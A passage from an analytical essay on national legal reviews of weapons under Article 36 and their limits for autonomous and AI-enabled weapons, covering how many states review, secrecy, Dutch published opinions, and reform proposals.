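More technical vocabulary would not be enough either. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Britain told the group that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Australia wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", which would leave reviewers to decide what is adequate. Stop Killer Robots had raised a similar problem in March, when it asked the group to require reviews of all relevant modifications, not just those with a "significant" effect.

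Treaties can be more exact than this. As the ICRC points out, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, among other conditions. Reviewers can easily check that number. A single maximum area for autonomous weapons would be harder to choose, because an area far too large for a city may be needlessly small for the open sea. Bans on particular targets or places would probably produce more consistent reviews than a single area limit or a general duty of control. Article 36's argument is therefore much stronger support for a treaty with specific rules than for just any treaty.

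The mandate for 2027 and 2028 does not guarantee specific rules, so the expert group could fulfil it with a document that adds no rule on human control. Løvold reports that one draft at the Review Conference would have had the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". A later draft mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected and the final text left the phrase out.

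## What is known about how reviews work in practice

Article 36 also claims that few states conduct weapons reviews, that the reviews are secret and narrow, and that nobody can show they keep bad weapons out of service. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it predates the CCW's debate on autonomous weapons.

### How many states review their weapons

The most detailed count dates from 2012. In *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, Rappert, Moyes and colleagues found seven states with formal review processes whose details were public: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They believed that Denmark, France and Germany also had formal processes, but found no public description of them. Another thirteen states, including Russia, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil and Finland, had indicated that they might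 have some process but had not given enough information to confirm it.

These groups add up to 23 states. Article 36 (2016) put the number of states with known review processes at fewer than 30, relying on the 2012 article and on a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015). Boulanin wrote that the "vast majority" of states had no review procedure. The figure of fewer than 20, which Buchan still used in 2026, comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). That article did not list the countries, but named Australia and New Zealand as the only two in the Asia-Pacific on record as conducting reviews.

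Article 36 counted under 30 states with a review process, while The Strategist counted under 20 known to conduct reviews. Because the two counts measure different things, the drop does not mean that states gave up reviewing. A state may have a procedure it never uses, or have none and still ask a lawyer about a particular purchase. The counts also depend on what governments choose to reveal. Switzerland, for example, has formally required reviews since 2007 but was among the 13 unclear cases in 2012.

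Some of the growth since the 2012 count is real. Germany set up a permanent steering group in 2015. The formal procedures in Estonia and Finland and the French instructions also came after the count, which did not list Estonia. Even so, Liivoja wrote in a 2024 Lieber Institute post that only "a handful of States" appeared to carry out reviews.

Article 36 is right that few states conduct reviews, though nobody has an exact figure. Even thirty would be less than a fifth of the Protocol's parties. Rappert and colleagues also cite ICRC findings that some states rely on the reviews of larger military powers when they acquire weapons, which does not fulfil their own duty to review them. For autonomous weapons, the total matters less than whether the states that develop or buy them conduct reviews. Article 36 noted in 2016 that nobody knew whether all of those states did.

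### What governments disclose

Governments say much more about their review procedures than about the results. For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), nine governments answered a questionnaire about who conducts their reviews, which law the reviewers apply and what evidence they use. The nine were Germany, New Zealand, Switzerland and six of the seven states with published procedures in 2012 (all but Australia).

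The Australian government and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security later convened three expert meetings on reviews of autonomous weapons. The first two took place in Sydney in 2023 and 2024, and the third in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), which summarises the Geneva meeting, government experts spent the first day presenting how their countries review weapons, including AI-enabled systems. Participation in this exchange was voluntary.

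Countries differ in who can see their reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the United States classifies its records because they contain secret and proprietary information, though it can share some of a review when it exports the weapon. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them to people who need to know. The public can request unclassified documents in Sweden and may be able to get official information in New Zealand, which only began keeping an internal record of its reviews in the decade before 2017.

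The Netherlands has gone furthest in making its reviews public. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the defence ministry's head of international law and secretary of its review commission, describes how this changed in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024). Until 2019 the public could not see the commission's opinions, although the government was willing to share its work with other governments. In 2020 the commission advised the minister to release almost all of its past opinions, with some redactions, and to publish new ones whenever possible. The opinions are now on the government's website, in Dutch.

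Boddens Hosang accepts that governments have reasons to keep reviews secret, since a review may reveal military capabilities, information that another state supplied in confidence, or a manufacturer's trade secrets. But he thinks officials can usually remove the sensitive passages or put them in a classified annex. Armed forces display much of their equipment openly, manufacturers advertise it, and a review does not cover how troops will use the weapon in a particular operation.

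The case for publishing weapons reviews is persuasive for ammunition but less so for autonomous weapons, because a useful review would describe the target profile and the conditions that confuse the sensors, and an enemy could exploit both. A government could still publish its legal reasoning and the general limits it set.

### Are the reviews too narrow?

Rappert and colleagues described four ways in which states interpret their duty narrowly:

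- They check mainly whether a weapon falls into a banned category and pay less attention to the general rules.
- They review physical weapons in their normal or intended use and neglect methods of warfare.
- They leave the decision to military lawyers or other experts who need not seek outside advice.
- They do not return to a weapon after seeing its effects in battle.

SIPRI's compendium gives some support to each criticism, but less to the one about banned categories. Norway's reviewers look beyond banned categories to the general rules, and then to ethical concerns and other countries' practice. American reviewers also ask whether a weapon would cause superfluous injury or is inherently indiscriminate, but the United States told SIPRI that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because they depend on the facts of an operation. That position is sensible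 for a rifle, but an autonomous weapon does part of the targeting itself, so a reviewer who leaves targeting to the commander leaves out much of the problem.

The United States partly filled this gap with a separate policy. As SIPRI described it in 2017, three senior officials had to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The design had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. This gave American officials a standard of control to apply, but the standard was very general and was only national policy.

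The criticism about methods of warfare is better supported. The Dutch commission had reviewed only one method by 2017, although ministry lawyers check military doctrine separately. US policy did not specifically require reviews of new methods.

States differ in the expertise they bring to reviews. The standing committees in countries such as Belgium and Germany include non-lawyers, and one of the Belgian commission's six permanent members is a military doctor. In Britain, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, lawyers conduct the reviews but can consult specialists.

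Some states can also reopen a review. Belgium's rules call for this when new information emerges, and a Dutch opinion may require another review after a set period. The Dutch commission extensively modified one opinion in 2015, but Boulanin and Verbruggen do not explain why. Rappert and colleagues had found few if any cases of a state revisiting a review because a weapon was causing unacceptable harm.

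One reason may be that governments do not collect the evidence. Britain had repeatedly given assurances that it had carefully weighed the military benefits of cluster munitions against the risks to civilians and found the weapons acceptable. But according to Rappert and colleagues, in 2005 it could not point to any data it had gathered on their humanitarian impact.

### Have reviews stopped any weapons?

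In 2016, Article 36 wrote that it saw no evidence of reviews stopping problematic weapons. Its only source was the 2012 article, which its founders, Moyes and Nash, had helped to write. That article made the narrower claim that there were few if any cases in which a state discovered a problem through a review and then promoted a new international standard. A state could abandon a weapon after a review without promoting a new standard.

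There is good evidence that reviews restrict weapons. The Netherlands told SIPRI that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and that the conditions bind its armed forces. The Belgian commission recommended guidelines on safe firing distances for non-lethal weapons.

One published Dutch review concerns the FN-303, a compressed-air launcher that the military police wanted for riot control. The Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, the working group that drafts the commission's opinions, wrote the review. In tests by TNO, a Dutch research institute, one of 39 shots tore the simulated skin; it was fired from three metres. The working group also considered the death of a student in Boston whom police had hit in the eye with an FN-303 projectile.

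The working group found that international law did not prohibit the launcher, but wanted the armed forces to treat it as a weapon, not as a safe alternative to one. The group also ruled out using it against visibly pregnant women or people visibly under 12 or over 65. These restrictions went further than Dutch police instructions, which set no age limits for comparable ammunition.

Other conditions do little to limit fighting. In another *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), the working group assessed two types of cannon ammunition that break up into tungsten fragments. It approved them subject to further assessment of matters such as exposure, workplace safety and the environment, but listed no operational restrictions. Its legal analysis covered cluster munitions, undetectable fragments, unnecessary suffering and environmental damage. It did not discuss whether troops could aim the ammunition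 at military targets, which they obviously could, but a review of an autonomous weapon would mainly have to establish whether the weapon could be directed at such targets.

Examples of refusals are harder to find. Sweden's review body can decline to approve a weapon, and at the time of Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium it conducted two or three reviews a year. In the Netherlands, officials can also reject a weapon, but they tell the applicant early if rejection is likely, so that the applicant can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. The compendium describes these arrangements without naming a weapon that failed review.

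Article 36's claim is difficult to prove or refute because a review can succeed without leaving a public record. If the Dutch navy withdraws a request after an informal warning, the review has worked, but there may be no published opinion to show it. A manufacturer may also change a design because it expects a review, and the reviewers may never learn of the earlier version. Supporters of reviews can therefore always say that there are successes no one sees.

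Reviewers may also be unlikely to reject weapons. Rappert and colleagues argue that after a government has spent years and large sums on a technology, its military lawyers may feel great, if unspoken, pressure to defend it. The military advantages are easy to assert, while evidence of long-term harm may not exist yet. Some reviewers, such as those in Belgium and Norway, can only advise, although Belgium usually follows the advice and Norway gives it significant weight. In New Zealand, by contrast, the armed forces may not acquire a weapon that fails its review, and nobody can appeal.

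Article 36's statement fairly describes the public evidence, but it is weak proof that reviews fail. The governments that recommend reviews as a safeguard are best placed to settle the matter, since they could publish the number of refusals and withdrawn requests each year without identifying any weapon. But even a good record on conventional weapons would not show how reviewers treat autonomy, and both Dutch opinions concern weapons that a person aims.

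### Expertise and the problems of AI

Reviewers can struggle even with simple weapons. The FN-303's projectile was a small piece of polystyrene with a metal weight in it, but the Dutch working group lacked the data and capacity to calculate its risk of internal injury, so it relied on published studies. Testing an autonomous weapon is much harder, and Boulanin warned in 2015 that this testing needs significant technical and financial resources. He thought this gave states a strong reason to share information and reduce the cost of testing.

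Netta Goussac, a lawyer and SIPRI researcher, and Rain Liivoja, who defended reviews in 2024, wrote *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026). The paper identifies four features of military AI that make it hard to review with methods that work for traditional weapons.

Reviewers may need to consider much more law than the rules on weapons, because armed forces use AI for targeting, command and intelligence. Human rights law may apply if troops use a system outside armed conflict, and the law on the use of force may apply if the system informs a decision to act in self-defence. Whether a use is lawful also depends more on the circumstances than on the system's design. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviews to identify the conditions for lawful use rather than give a single yes or no.

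Iterative development causes another problem, because a review normally takes place at a fixed point, on the assumption that its findings will remain valid while the weapon is in service. Developers increasingly supply military AI as a service and keep updating or retraining it, so the reviewer has to decide when a change makes the system new enough to need another review. The CCW's expert group failed to agree on this question in September 2026.

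Reliability is probably the most serious difficulty. To judge a weapon, a reviewer must be able to foresee its effects in normal use. Tests of a traditional weapon measure properties such as accuracy or error rate. An AI system may be opaque, so that nobody can inspect its reasoning, and brittle, so that it performs much worse in conditions missing from its training data. An enemy may also tamper with the system, for example by manipulating its training data, which can make it misclassify targets in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal.

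The Netherlands told SIPRI in 2017 that its reviews did not usually consider reliability, because procurement officials already did. This division of labour would not suit autonomous weapons. Procurement officials mainly want a weapon that works and does not endanger its users, while a lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what conditions.

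Private companies hold much of the information and expertise that reviewers need. Goussac and Liivoja mention trade secrets, liability, classification and reviewers' limited technical knowledge as possible barriers. The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. It does use the manufacturer's technical specifications and corroborates them as far as it can, but it might not be able to check much if the weapon uses an opaque AI model.

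Goussac and Liivoja still regard reviews as essential, partly because the law requires them. Like Buchan, they find support for the duty to review weapons in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. They add that the article's wording is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, which makes it a better basis for reviewing AI that changes in service.

They also value reviews as a way to build confidence between states. Nuclear and chemical weapons have international verification regimes, but military AI has none, so national reviews are the main way for a state to show that it can use its systems lawfully. They think a state could do this by explaining how it conducts reviews, at what stages and against which standards, without revealing the result of any particular review.

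Openness about procedures would be useful but would build only limited confidence, because states following identical procedures can set limits as different as those of State A and State B. For reviews to reassure anyone about autonomous weapons, it seems states need to disclose some of the results, at least the general limits on use.

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviews are "essential but insufficient", mainly because even a review well adapted to AI can only apply existing law. Article 36 gave the same reason ten years earlier. Goussac and Liivoja put more weight than Article 36 does on what reviewers learn from examining real systems, which they consider indispensable to an informed debate about new rules.

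### Article 36's proposals for better reviews

In 2016 Article 36 wanted the CCW to discuss reviews of all weapons, separately from the talks on autonomy. It worked with Harvard's human rights clinic on a comparison that drew on EU and British rules for fields such as medicines and pesticides, where regulators also have to deal with unknown risks to health. The early findings supported phased reviews, automatic reassessment, independent enforcement, the use of experts from several disciplines, careful assessment of health effects, and publication of some results or procedures.

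The comparison with medicines has a British precedent. After the widespread use of CS gas in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a government-appointed committee under Himsworth concluded that officials should treat such agents more like drugs than weapons when deciding whether to approve them. Rappert and colleagues took this to mean that the agents should be tested before deployment in a way outsiders can examine, and monitored afterwards, much as health authorities track a drug's side effects. They also wanted governments to publish their evidence and criteria.

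Monitoring would correct the failure to revisit weapons after use, and it would suit AI systems that change in service. It would also help with a dilemma that Rappert and colleagues take from David Collingridge's work on the control of technology. A government can control a technology most easily when it is new, but it has little evidence of harm then. By the time the evidence appears, change is expensive. Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions flexible. A state could, for example, approve an autonomous weapon for two years and require new evidence before renewal.

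But the comparison with medicines is limited, because patients and doctors can report side effects to a regulator in their own country, while the people a weapon harms usually live abroad, perhaps in territory the enemy controls. They usually have no easy way to reach the ministry that approved the weapon, so someone else would have to collect the evidence for them.

Publishing results would reduce secrecy and let outsiders check whether reviews stop weapons. The Dutch experience suggests that this is practical, at least for simpler weapons. Broader review teams would help to correct narrow legal readings and fill gaps in expertise, but they would not make an opaque model understandable or give reviewers access to a company's data. A defence ministry could address the lack of access by refusing to buy a system unless the supplier hands over its test results.

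Better guidance would help states that have no procedure yet. The Strategist reported in 2019 that an update to the ICRC's 2006 guide was forthcoming. In 2024, the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* still described the update as a project it had decided to begin, intended to reflect current practice and the challenges of new technology.

Independent enforcement would address the most defects, because an outside body could act against states that conduct no reviews or ignore their reviewers. It is also the least likely reform. In 2012, Rappert and colleagues considered an international body politically implausible, and it still seems so, since the expert group could not agree even on when to review modified weapons. A national body outside the defence ministry, like Sweden's, is more realistic. It could insist on proper evidence and publish its decisions, but it would still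 have no agreed standard of human control to enforce.
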